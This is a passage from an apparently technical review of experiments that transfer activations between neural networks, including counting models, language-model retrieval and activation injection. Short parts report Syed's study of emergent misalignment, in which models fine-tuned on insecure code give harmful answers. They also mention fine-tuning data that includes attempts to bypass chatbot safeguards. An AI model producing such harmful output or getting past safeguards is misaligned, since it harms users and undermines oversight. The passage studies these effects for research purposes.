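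Grant and colleagues made such swaps in the token embeddings. IIA was 80% for transformers trained on ordinary sequences and 94% for those trained with void tokens. (One table in the paper lists the 94% score under the shared-token task, but in the text it belongs to the void-token version.) Grant and colleagues attribute the lower score to transformers that rely partly on position.

The attention mechanism is well suited to such a sum. At each position, its output is

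Σᵢ sᵢvᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼ, with sᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

Here q is a vector computed from the current token, and kᵢ and vᵢ are vectors computed from token i. The weight sᵢ determines how much token i contributes, and d is the number of dimensions. If the transformer has no information about position, identical tokens contribute the same amount. In a one-layer transformer trained on simplified sequences, Grant and colleagues added one more token's contribution to the sum and its weight to the denominator. This moved the end of the sequence as predicted every time.

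The failed swap therefore shows only that the transformer does not store the count for later use at that layer and position. The transformer must still compute something related to the count, because at each step it has to determine whether any responses remain. But in a two-layer transformer, the second layer's output at one position cannot influence later positions. If an experimenter changed the count there from one to five, the next token would be a response either way, and the transformer would then recompute the original count and stop. A score for the whole sequence would record a failure even though the experimenter had found the count and changed it.

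Larger transformers can also have an explicit count at a single position. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports ten features in the first two layers of a language model that respond to the number of characters so far in a line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The count is therefore available at that position, but a model could still recompute it for each new token.

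### Exchanges between GRUs and transformers

MAS exchanged all the behaviourally relevant information between the hidden states, and between the input embeddings, of basic-task GRUs that differed only in their random starting point. Between GRUs and transformers, it succeeded for the embeddings but gave a low IIA for the hidden states. Grant reports these results in a chart without exact values.

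The low score for the hidden states was predictable from the whole-activation swaps, because Grant reports only the lowest score among the four swap directions, and no swap at one position can affect the transformer much, whatever the source. Even two identical copies of the same transformer would have scored low. The score shows that the two architectures' states are not interchangeable, but it is weak evidence about whether they encode numbers similarly. A separate score for swaps from the transformer into the GRU would be more informative, because the GRU carries a swapped value forward.

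A comparison between a GRU and an LSTM would avoid this problem because both must carry the count in a recurrent state. Grant lists LSTMs among the networks studied but does not describe any exchange between an LSTM and a GRU.

CKA and RSA may have failed to reveal this difference because the hidden states differ mainly by token type. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2026) reports that in recurrent networks that output repeated copies of a sequence, the average state for each output symbol dominates the main directions of variation. The number of steps remaining becomes visible in a few dimensions only after the experimenter subtracts these averages. If the same holds here, two networks could get a high similarity score just for separating demonstrations from responses, which both must do.

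RSA was low at the embeddings for both kinds of pair, perhaps because there are few distinct embeddings to compare. Without the end token, which Grant excluded, the basic task has only six token types, so the 1,000 sampled embeddings contain at most six different vectors and fifteen different non-zero distances. RSA ranks these distances, so tiny differences can reorder any that are nearly equal. This would explain why an ordinary correlation between the same tables was close to its maximum for pairs of GRUs.

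### A count on a line and a count on a circle

DAS can succeed for the count in each of two networks, yet transferring the count between them can still fail if one stores it along a line and the other around a circle. DAS succeeds because it puts each value back into the same network, which stores it the same way. Suppose network A stores the count n as n steps along its line, and network B stores it as an angle of 18n degrees, so that twenty counts make one full turn.

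A rotation with a single scaling factor preserves the ratios between distances. But the counts 1 and 20 are 19 times as far apart as 1 and 2 in A, whereas in B they are neighbours, as far apart as 1 and 2.

We can calculate how many swaps from A into B could succeed if B reads the count from the nearest of its twenty angles. The values from A always lie on a straight line in the plane of B's circle.

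- If the line misses the centre of the circle, all its points lie within less than half a turn. This range overlaps at most 11 of the 20 angular sectors, so B misreads at least nine counts.
- If the line goes through the centre, its points lie in only two opposite directions, so at most two counts can be right.

If all counts are equally common, IIA in this direction can therefore be at most 55%, even though both networks could score 100% on DAS. Neither a larger aligned subspace nor a general linear map would help, because B reads only the plane and the line would still be straight when projected onto it. A non-linear map could bend the line into a circle, but it would bring back the problems described in the previous section.

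Trained networks show both arrangements. The states of Grant and colleagues' GRUs step along lines, while *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026) describes an LSTM that counts from 1 to 10 with a state that rotates by about 0.6 to 0.8 radians per step. At that rate, the state completes a turn in roughly 8 to 10 steps, which nearly matches the task's range.

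The task can also favour one arrangement. In modular addition, numbers wrap around to zero when they reach a limit P, as hours do on a clock. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that networks trained on this task consistently place the number i at an angle of 2πi/P on a circle, which puts the last number next to zero.

### GRUs trained on different counting tasks

Grant compared GRUs trained on the basic task with GRUs trained on the other versions. DAS could align a single number variable in the basic, remainder and rounding GRUs. If two GRUs represented numbers the same way, their MAS score should be close to these DAS scores. Grant reports that it was not, and concludes that GRUs represent numbers differently depending on the task.

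The remainder GRU may not hold the same quantity, because it could solve its task by storing only the remainder. Swaps within this GRU would not show whether it does, since counts of 7 and 3 before the trigger lead to the same number of responses, however many demonstrations follow. The remainders also repeat in a cycle of four, which might favour a circular arrangement. Grant's analysis does not separate these explanations.

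Missing information is less likely to explain a failed exchange between the basic GRU and the rounding GRU. After seven demonstrations, the rounding GRU must produce six responses if the trigger comes next, but nine if one more demonstration comes first. After six demonstrations, it must produce six in both cases. It therefore has to distinguish every count until the trigger appears, as the basic GRU does. A failed exchange is more likely to reflect a difference in how the two networks encode the count.

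The shared-token GRU is the hardest to interpret. Grant does not list it among the networks that DAS could align, and orthogonal maps performed poorly on such GRUs in the earlier study. The reported MAS score includes swaps within each network, so a low score for a pair with this GRU could come entirely from the GRU's own poor alignment.

### Counting and arithmetic

Grant's arithmetic experiment compares the basic count with the number of operations left and with the running total, which ranges from 0 to 20. MAS aligned both arithmetic variables between GRUs trained on arithmetic. It also aligned the count in the basic GRUs with the number of operations left, but aligned it less successfully with the running total.

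Part of that gap came from the range of values. When Grant restricted the running total to 1 to 10, the same range as the number of operations, IIA rose considerably but stayed below the level for operations left. Some of the remaining difference could come from the mix of values, because restricting the range does not necessarily make each value equally common in both comparisons.

Grant considers the results consistent with networks representing numbers differently for arithmetic and for incremental counting. This fits how the networks use the variables. The number of remaining operations falls by one at a time and determines when the sequence ends, as the count does during the responses. The running total can jump by many units in either direction, and the network has to output it as a specific symbol. The successful exchange is good evidence that a variable can have a common form in networks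 with different inputs and outputs. It doesn't show whether this holds across architectures, because every network in this comparison is a GRU.

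## Transferring activations between language models

Most of what a language model computes has no known causal model as exact as those for the counting tasks, so experiments that move activations between language models usually transfer the whole activation at some layer and position instead of one named variable. Many do not intervene on the receiving model. They fit a map from one model's activations to another's and test whether each translated activation is closest to the other model's activation for the same text. This test, called retrieval, is a form of decoding, so passing it does not show that the receiving model could use the translated activation.

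### Fine-tuned versions of one model

Grant applied MAS to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Grant fine-tuned, or further trained, six copies of the model, three on toxic text and three on non-toxic text. The toxic text consisted of messages with any toxicity label, attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards, and the less preferred of two chatbot replies.

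Each version continued 32-token prompts of both kinds for another 64 tokens. Grant then trained the maps with stepwise MAS, which swaps activations at every position up to a chosen one, to make the receiving model predict the tokens the source model had generated. From the chosen position on, the receiving model's input is the source model's text. IIA here is the share of individual tokens the receiving model predicts correctly.

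Pairs of toxic models had a higher IIA than pairs of one toxic and one non-toxic model, but pairs of non-toxic models did not differ significantly from the mixed pairs. Grant presents the result as a proof of principle that developers might diagnose toxicity in a new model by comparing its activations with those of known toxic models.

The experiment exchanges everything that affects behaviour, so it doesn't isolate a variable for toxicity. The score also mixes internal differences with differences in output. Even if a swap gives a non-toxic model perfect information about what a toxic model has read, the non-toxic model may still choose a different next word because of its fine-tuning, and the swap would count as a failure. To separate the two, an experimenter could measure how often the models choose the same token when both read the same text. The experimenter could also measure how many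 tokens the receiving model gets right without a swap, since it can predict some of them from the source's text alone.

All six versions started from the same weights, so their activations had the same coordinates before fine-tuning. Even a very high IIA would therefore not show that separately trained models learn the same representation.

*Weight Patching* (2026) uses this common ancestry. It copies a component's activation from a specialised model into the base model and measures how far this restores the specialised behaviour. Both models process the same prompt, so the effect reflects what the specialised training changed rather than a variable's value on a different input.

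### Retrieval between independently trained models

Separately trained models have no common coordinates, so the experimenter needs a map before comparing individual activations. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) studied the Goldfish models, small transformers that share an architecture but have different vocabularies, each trained on text in a single language. Zhou and colleagues gave two models translations of the same sentences, averaged each model's activations over each sentence, and found the rotation that brought the two sets of averages closest together. At the final layer, a held-out sentence's rotated activation was nearest to its translation's activation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation.

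Less restricted maps came closer to the other model's activations but matched fewer sentences. A general linear map with a constant shift reduced the mean squared error from 0.69 to 0.44, but its retrieval accuracy was only 81.4%. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because retrieval compares angles, which a rotation preserves.

Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, compared models that differ more from one another. Four were transformers from different developers, and the fifth was Mamba, which compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size. They reduced all the activations to the same number of dimensions and then, as in MAS, rotated them into a common space with one orthogonal matrix per model. But they chose the matrices to bring the models' activations on the same text together, not to produce any behaviour. At the final layer,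 retrieval among 32 held-out texts succeeded 91% to 93% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing.

In the middle layers, the rotations retrieved 26% to 40% of the texts, while a separate linear map for each pair of models retrieved 56% to 67%. The low middle-layer retrieval matters for interventions because a swap at the final layer leaves the receiving model almost no computation that could use the imported value. The common space also worked poorly for mathematical expressions, where retrieval among ten items was 30%.

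Gabriel and colleagues then tried to use the common space to choose the best model for each question. On four types of task, this never worked better than always using the strongest model. A question's position in the space mostly revealed the type of question, which is why it had seemed to predict whether one of the models, Pythia, would answer correctly. Pythia got 21 of 24 factual questions right and none of 24 arithmetic questions.

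A sparse autoencoder can also supply a common space. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary of features for four language models with about a billion parameters each. Each model has its own linear maps into and out of the dictionary. On average, the dictionary explained 80% of the variance in a model's activations when it used that model's feature strengths, and 75% when it used another model's. The method favours the 75% figure because training directly rewards reconstruction across models, and because the test chose the active features by a vote across all four models, including the one whose activation was being reconstructed.

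Ognev and colleagues also tested how replacing a model's activation with its reconstruction affects the model's predictions. Replacing the activation with its average harms the predictions. Reconstructions from the shared dictionary avoided 95.7% of that harm, compared with 96.3% for a dictionary trained on that model alone. Because each reconstruction came from the model's own activation, the test shows that the shared dictionary preserves most of what each model uses, but not that one model can use another's activation.

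Similarity scores computed without fitting a map can be badly misleading for language models. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared two small models, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, in trained and untrained versions. At the middle layers, CKA was about 0.01 for the trained models and 0.8 for the untrained ones. But a measure of whether texts have the same nearest neighbours in both models was higher for the trained models, at 0.18 to 0.30, than for the untrained ones, at about 0.05. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the CKA result to a few dimensions with very large values.

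### Injecting translated activations

*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) tests whether a map that matches activations closely also lets the receiving model use the translated activations. Chen and colleagues used linear maps with a constant shift to transfer sparse-autoencoder features between language models of different sizes, and reported that small and large models learn substantially compatible features. Zhang and Xin describe that line of work as mainly about whether features transfer offline, which they consider a weaker requirement than the receiving model being able to compute with a translated activation.

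The source model was Pythia-160M and the receiving model was Pythia-410M. Both belong to a family of transformers that share a tokenizer, so the same prompt gives both models the same tokens. A linear map was trained to predict the larger model's layer 16 activations, rescaled to unit length, from the smaller model's layer 8 activations. Each layer is about two-thirds of the way through its model. The map's output had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the target activations.

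The task had 396 questions that required combining several facts from a passage. Both models read the passage and the question, and Zhang and Xin counted how often the larger model's output contained the correct answer as a complete word or phrase.

| Condition | Outputs with the correct answer, % |
|---|---|
| No injection | 8.8 |
| Larger model's own activations reinserted | 8.8 |
| Text from the smaller model instead of the passage | 8.3 |
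| Small amount of translated activation added | 9.3 |
| Partial replacement (30% setting) | 4.9 |
| Full replacement | 0.3 |
| Full replacement, rescaled to natural length | 0.8 |
| Translated activations from the wrong question | 0.6 |
| Random vectors of natural length | 0.0 |
| Zeros | 0.3 |

Adding a small amount of translated activation had no reliable benefit, as the confidence interval for the difference from no injection included zero. But there was little to gain. The larger model answered only 35 of the 396 questions correctly by itself, and its input already included everything in the smaller model's input. The smaller model's text did not help either.

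The collapse under full replacement is more informative, because reinserting the larger model's own activations did no harm. Part of the problem was scale, since the translated vectors had an average length of 0.85 and the larger model's own activations averaged 68.7. Correcting the length raised the number of correct answers only from one to three. Translated activations from the wrong question gave about two correct answers, so using activations from the right question had no measurable advantage. These counts are too small to support Zhang and Xin's interpretation of the wrong-question control, which is that the translated activations still carry some information about their own question.

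A cosine similarity of 0.97 still leaves an angle of about 13 degrees. By hand calculation, a vector of length 68.7 that points 13 degrees off misses its target by about 16. The effect of this error depends on its direction. If most activations have a large component in common, a map can achieve a high cosine similarity by reproducing that component while losing the smaller differences that determine the answer. Cárdenas Piepereit found an extreme case in a different setting, where average activations had a cosine similarity of almost 1 even for random pairs of words, because one early token dominated the average.

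Zhang and Xin fitted the map to activations, so its training included no information about which errors would disrupt the larger model. A map trained on the larger model's answers might have scored higher, but maps trained this way can succeed even when the networks have no similarity. The result is therefore evidence against assuming that the larger model can use activations because they closely match its own. It is weaker evidence about whether the two Pythia models share variables.

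Cárdenas Piepereit also tested retrieval and injection with the same maps, but between models from different developers. A small neural network learned to map middle-layer activations from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, from Qwen2 to Mistral-7B, and from Phi-3 to Mistral. It retrieved the right activation among 20 held-out questions 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance and 5% to 15% for networks with random weights. A map from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, which reads text in both directions, did no better than chance.

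For the injection, Cárdenas Piepereit gave the receiving model only the prompt "Answer:", replaced the activation at the prompt's last token with a translated activation for one of ten questions, and let the model write 25 tokens. The injection succeeded if the model's activations for its own output were closer to those for the source question than to those for any of the 19 other questions. The control injected the translated activation of a different question.

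| Source and receiving model | Retrieval, % | Injection, % | Control injection, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 45 | 23.3 | 0 |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 50 | 0 | near 0 |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 45 | 0 | near 0 |

The one positive result depends on seven successes in 30 trials. The published test uses only the trials in which the two kinds of injection had different outcomes. There were seven of these, and all favoured the real injection. The probability of a split this uneven by chance is 1.6%, or 4.7% after correction for testing three pairs of models. With six successes, the corrected figure would have been 9.4%. The 30 trials came from ten questions with three random seeds each, so as few as three questions could account for all the successes.

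The failures with Mistral are hard to interpret too. The translated vector summarises a whole question but was injected at a single token, where Mistral might not be able to use even its own summary of the question. Injecting Mistral's own activations at the same place would test this. The criterion for success also covers only the topic, so a model that wrote about the right subject could pass without answering the question. Cárdenas Piepereit therefore claims only that an activation pattern with a causal effect transferred, not that its meaning did.

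Both studies are small projects by independent researchers, and neither defines a causal variable. Both find that retrieval or a close match does not guarantee a useful injection, and this finding is better supported than any estimate of how often injection works.

### Patching facts between monolingual models

Zhou and colleagues obtained a more positive result with their Goldfish models. Boguraev and colleagues had shown that learned grammatical directions transfer between languages within one multilingual model. Zhou and colleagues instead moved activations between models that had each learned a different language.

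Suppose the English model is given "The capital of Japan is" and the German model is given "Die Hauptstadt von Frankreich ist" (the capital of France is). The experimenters rotate the English model's activation at "Japan" and substitute it for the German model's activation at "Frankreich". They do this at every layer from a chosen one to the last, so that the imported activation is available to later tokens at each of these layers. If the German model can use it, the German word for Tokyo should become more likely.

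Zhou and colleagues reused the rotations from the retrieval experiment, which they had fitted to averages over whole sentences, not to facts or to the German model's answers. This strongly guards against a map that learns the task on its own. In the table, n is the number of pairs of facts, and the random activations have the same mean and covariance as the English model's activations.

| Fact | n | German model's own activation, % | Rotated English activation, % | Random activation, % |
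|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 870 | 97.6 | 79.7 | 48.5 |
| Country of a city | 870 | 96.2 | 74.7 | 43.3 |
| Continent of a country | 398 | 87.9 | 53.3 | 5.3 |
| City of a landmark | 450 | 76.7 | 60.7 | 38.9 |
| Author of a work | 132 | 54.5 | 47.0 | 17.4 |
| Composer of a work | 56 | 75.0 | 78.6 | 64.3 |
| Inventor of an invention | 56 | 55.4 | 69.6 | 39.3 |

The rotated activations succeeded more often than the random ones for every type of fact, and the difference was clear for the four types with at least 398 pairs. The 53% success rate for continents is well above chance, since random activations succeeded only 5% of the time. For inventors, the English activations did better than the German model's own, probably because the sample was small.

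These percentages count a swap as successful if it raises the probability of the new answer at all, even if the original answer stays far more likely, so they are not IIA. Zhou and colleagues describe the German model's predictions as flipping to the English model's answer, but a rise in probability is not enough to show that. They saw this problem themselves with a general linear map, which tended to raise the probability of both capitals, often the original one more, so they left that map out of the main results.

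Across five receiving languages, the success rate for capitals was 66% to 85%, compared with 76% to 98% for the receiving models' own activations. These figures use the best starting layer for each language. For German, that layer gave 85%, whereas the fixed layer in the table gave 79.7%. The 870 pairs come from only 30 countries, so the uncertainty is greater than it would be for 870 independent pairs.

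Several differences could explain why rotated activations helped here while Zhang and Xin's translations failed. Zhou and colleagues changed one position instead of the whole prompt, used models of equal size, and counted even tiny improvements as successes. Their results suggest that the models encode the identity of a country or city in forms that a rotation can partly match. They did not isolate that identity from the rest of the activation. The experiment also does not compare architectures, because all the patched models share one.

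### Directions for misaligned behaviour

An experimenter can also transfer a fixed direction instead of the activation for a particular input. Syed (2026) did this in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* for models whose fine-tuning had unintended effects. Language models fine-tuned on insecure code may respond to unrelated prompts with harmful answers or unrequested code, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

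Syed fine-tuned four models from different families on the same insecure code and counted how many of 115 ordinary prompts produced code. For each model, Syed subtracted the average activation before fine-tuning from the average afterwards to get a direction. Removing this direction while the model ran reduced the number of code responses from 70 to 32 in Qwen, from 83 to 32 in Llama, from 49 to 28 in Gemma and from 55 to 17 in Ministral. Random directions of the same length had far less effect in every model except Gemma, where the result was borderline.

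Syed transferred a direction by fitting a linear map between two models' activations on the 115 prompts and applying it to the source model's direction. Six of the twelve transfers reduced the number of responses with code, by 13 to 46. The direction from Qwen reduced the number in Llama from 79 to 33.

Syed also tested controls, and for all six reductions, a random direction or one perpendicular to the transferred direction worked comparably well. The reductions are therefore weak evidence for a shared representation. The direction from Gemma also reduced Qwen's code responses by more than Qwen's own direction did (43 against 38), which would be surprising if the effect depended on matching Qwen's representation of misalignment.

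Syed suggests that the receiving models may be sensitive to disturbances near the relevant activations. Another possible explanation is that the transferred directions were longer than the models' own, and subtracting any direction of that length disrupted the behaviour. Random directions had almost no effect when they matched a model's own direction in length, but a large effect when they matched a transferred one. In either case, a drop in unwanted behaviour does not show that a map has carried over the representation behind it.

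### A named variable exchanged between separately trained systems

No arXiv preprint since the start of 2025 appears to measure IIA for a named variable between independently pretrained language models. Studies of named variables, such as those by Mueller and colleagues and by Muratore and Mathis, swap activations only within a single model. But MAS could train maps between two models using the input pairs and counterfactual labels in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark.

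Several projects in 2026 let language models exchange activations instead of text. *Portable Semantics, Private Dialects* (Marincat, 2026) lists one that gives each model a pair of adapters to a common interface, and another, StateBridge, that rotates one model's activations into another's input space. Marincat's own experiment is the closest to the topic of this report, because it compares systems that share a pretrained model but learned to communicate separately. Each system consists of four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, with the original weights frozen and a small set of added weights trained. The copies work in sequence, and each passes on only a "packet" of two 896-number vectors.

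The task is arithmetic modulo 17. If the running value is 9 and the next instruction adds 12, the new value is 4, because 21 − 17 = 4. Each copy reads only its own instruction, so the packet has to carry the running value. Marincat replaced a packet in one system with a packet from another and checked whether the receiving system finished the calculation correctly from the imported value. This is an interchange intervention on a named variable, and the proportion of correct results is in effect an IIA.

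Marincat trained six such systems, which give 30 ordered pairs. Within each system, every swap succeeded. Packets also transferred perfectly in both directions, without any map, between two systems that started from the same random weights but were trained on the data in different orders. A second pair with shared starting weights was partly compatible, with success rates as low as 75% and 87.5% in the weakest groups of tests.

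In the other 26 directions, the systems had different starting weights and needed a map. Marincat fitted maps to packets for nine of the 17 values and tested them on the other eight. No map passed in any direction, since passing required at least 90% in every group of tests. The average success rates on the eight new values were:

| Map | New values, % |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Orthogonal | 36 |
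| General linear | 20 |
| Small neural network | 10 |
| Guessing | 6 |

The orthogonal maps did far better on the nine values used for fitting. When Marincat moved these values to sequence positions that the fitting had not covered, an average of 99.8% of swaps succeeded. The maps had therefore learned where each of the nine values belonged in the receiving system, but not a general rule that also worked for values left out of the fitting.

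A rotation relating the two codes may still exist despite this failure. The average packets for nine values differ along at most eight directions, so they don't show how to rotate any other direction. If the values lay around a circle in a plane, nine would determine the right rotation for the other eight. But if each value had a largely separate direction, the maps would fail on new values even if a perfect rotation existed. Marincat also cautions that the codes may still be alignable.

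The gap between 99.8% and 36% is also relevant to Grant's counting experiments, which use the same range of counts for training and testing. A high IIA there could mean that two networks arrange numbers in the same way, or only that the map matches each count seen in training separately. Leaving some counts out when training the map would help distinguish these explanations, provided that the remaining counts cover all the directions the networks use.
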